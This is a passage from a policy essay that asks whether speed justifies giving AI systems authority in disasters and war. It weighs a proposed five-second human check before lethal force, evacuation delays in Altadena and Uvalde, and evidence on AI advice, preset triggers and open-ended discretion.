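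*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from the US policy group ARI, proposes a delay of at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. It relies partly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers given less than about three seconds could not form even a basic picture of the situation, and their understanding kept improving as they got more time, up to about seven seconds. The proposal exempts systems that shoot down incoming projectiles, because the projectiles leave no time for a person to think.

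Five seconds is enough to take in a warning on a screen but not to judge whether to evacuate a neighbourhood. Most evacuations leave time for a longer check. If a machine had proposed the order for west Altadena at 2:18 and a commander had spent ten minutes checking it, the order would still have gone out 57 minutes earlier than it did. An earthquake 50 kilometres away leaves only six seconds of warning, and even a five-second check would use up nearly all of it.

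### Three grants of power

"Giving AI authority" can mean letting it advise, letting it apply a trigger that people agreed on beforehand, or letting it act at its own discretion. The evidence differs for each.

Advice from an AI could address much of the information delay in these cases, because someone already knew what the decision-maker needed to know. There is fairly good evidence that AI can find and sort such information, but the Copenhagen trial on emergency calls found no significant improvement when dispatchers saw the AI's advice.

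Triggers agreed in advance, such as those for Japan's automatic train brakes and the UN fund's hurricane payment to Cuba, have the best record. Simple rules like these don't need a machine that can reason about new situations, and most don't need AI.

The disaster record provides the least evidence about open-ended discretion, the power Hill and Gerras have in mind. The cases suggest that greater speed alone would usually have saved little, which weakens the main argument for giving AI such discretion. They don't show whether an AI system would have judged better than the commanders in Altadena or Uvalde. Someone who favours autonomy because they expect better judgment could still be right, but would need evidence from realistic replays of past emergencies in which the system did not know the outcome.

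### Are disasters a fair sample?

War differs from disasters because an enemy may respond to each gain in speed with one of its own, which a hurricane cannot do. Hill and Gerras limit their claim to high-intensity war and accept that people working with AI will probably do well in some other settings. Cyberattacks may also leave defenders only seconds to respond. Evidence from evacuations is a poor guide to how much speed matters in war or cyberdefense.

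The sample could also understate how often machines already save time, because there may be no public inquiry when an automatic system stops a train safely.

Many other decisions are less urgent than those made in a disaster. Courts, benefits offices and drug regulators usually have days or months to decide, so if human reaction time seldom causes most of the delay in a flood, it is even less likely to be the main problem in their work. AI may still be cheaper or more consistent in such work, but those arguments for using it don't depend on speed.

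Two emergencies that leave equally little time to respond may call for giving an AI different powers. A tsunami from a nearby earthquake and a nuclear missile can both arrive within half an hour. An automatic tsunami siren is worth having despite the risk of false alarms, but a mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions, and nobody could call it back.
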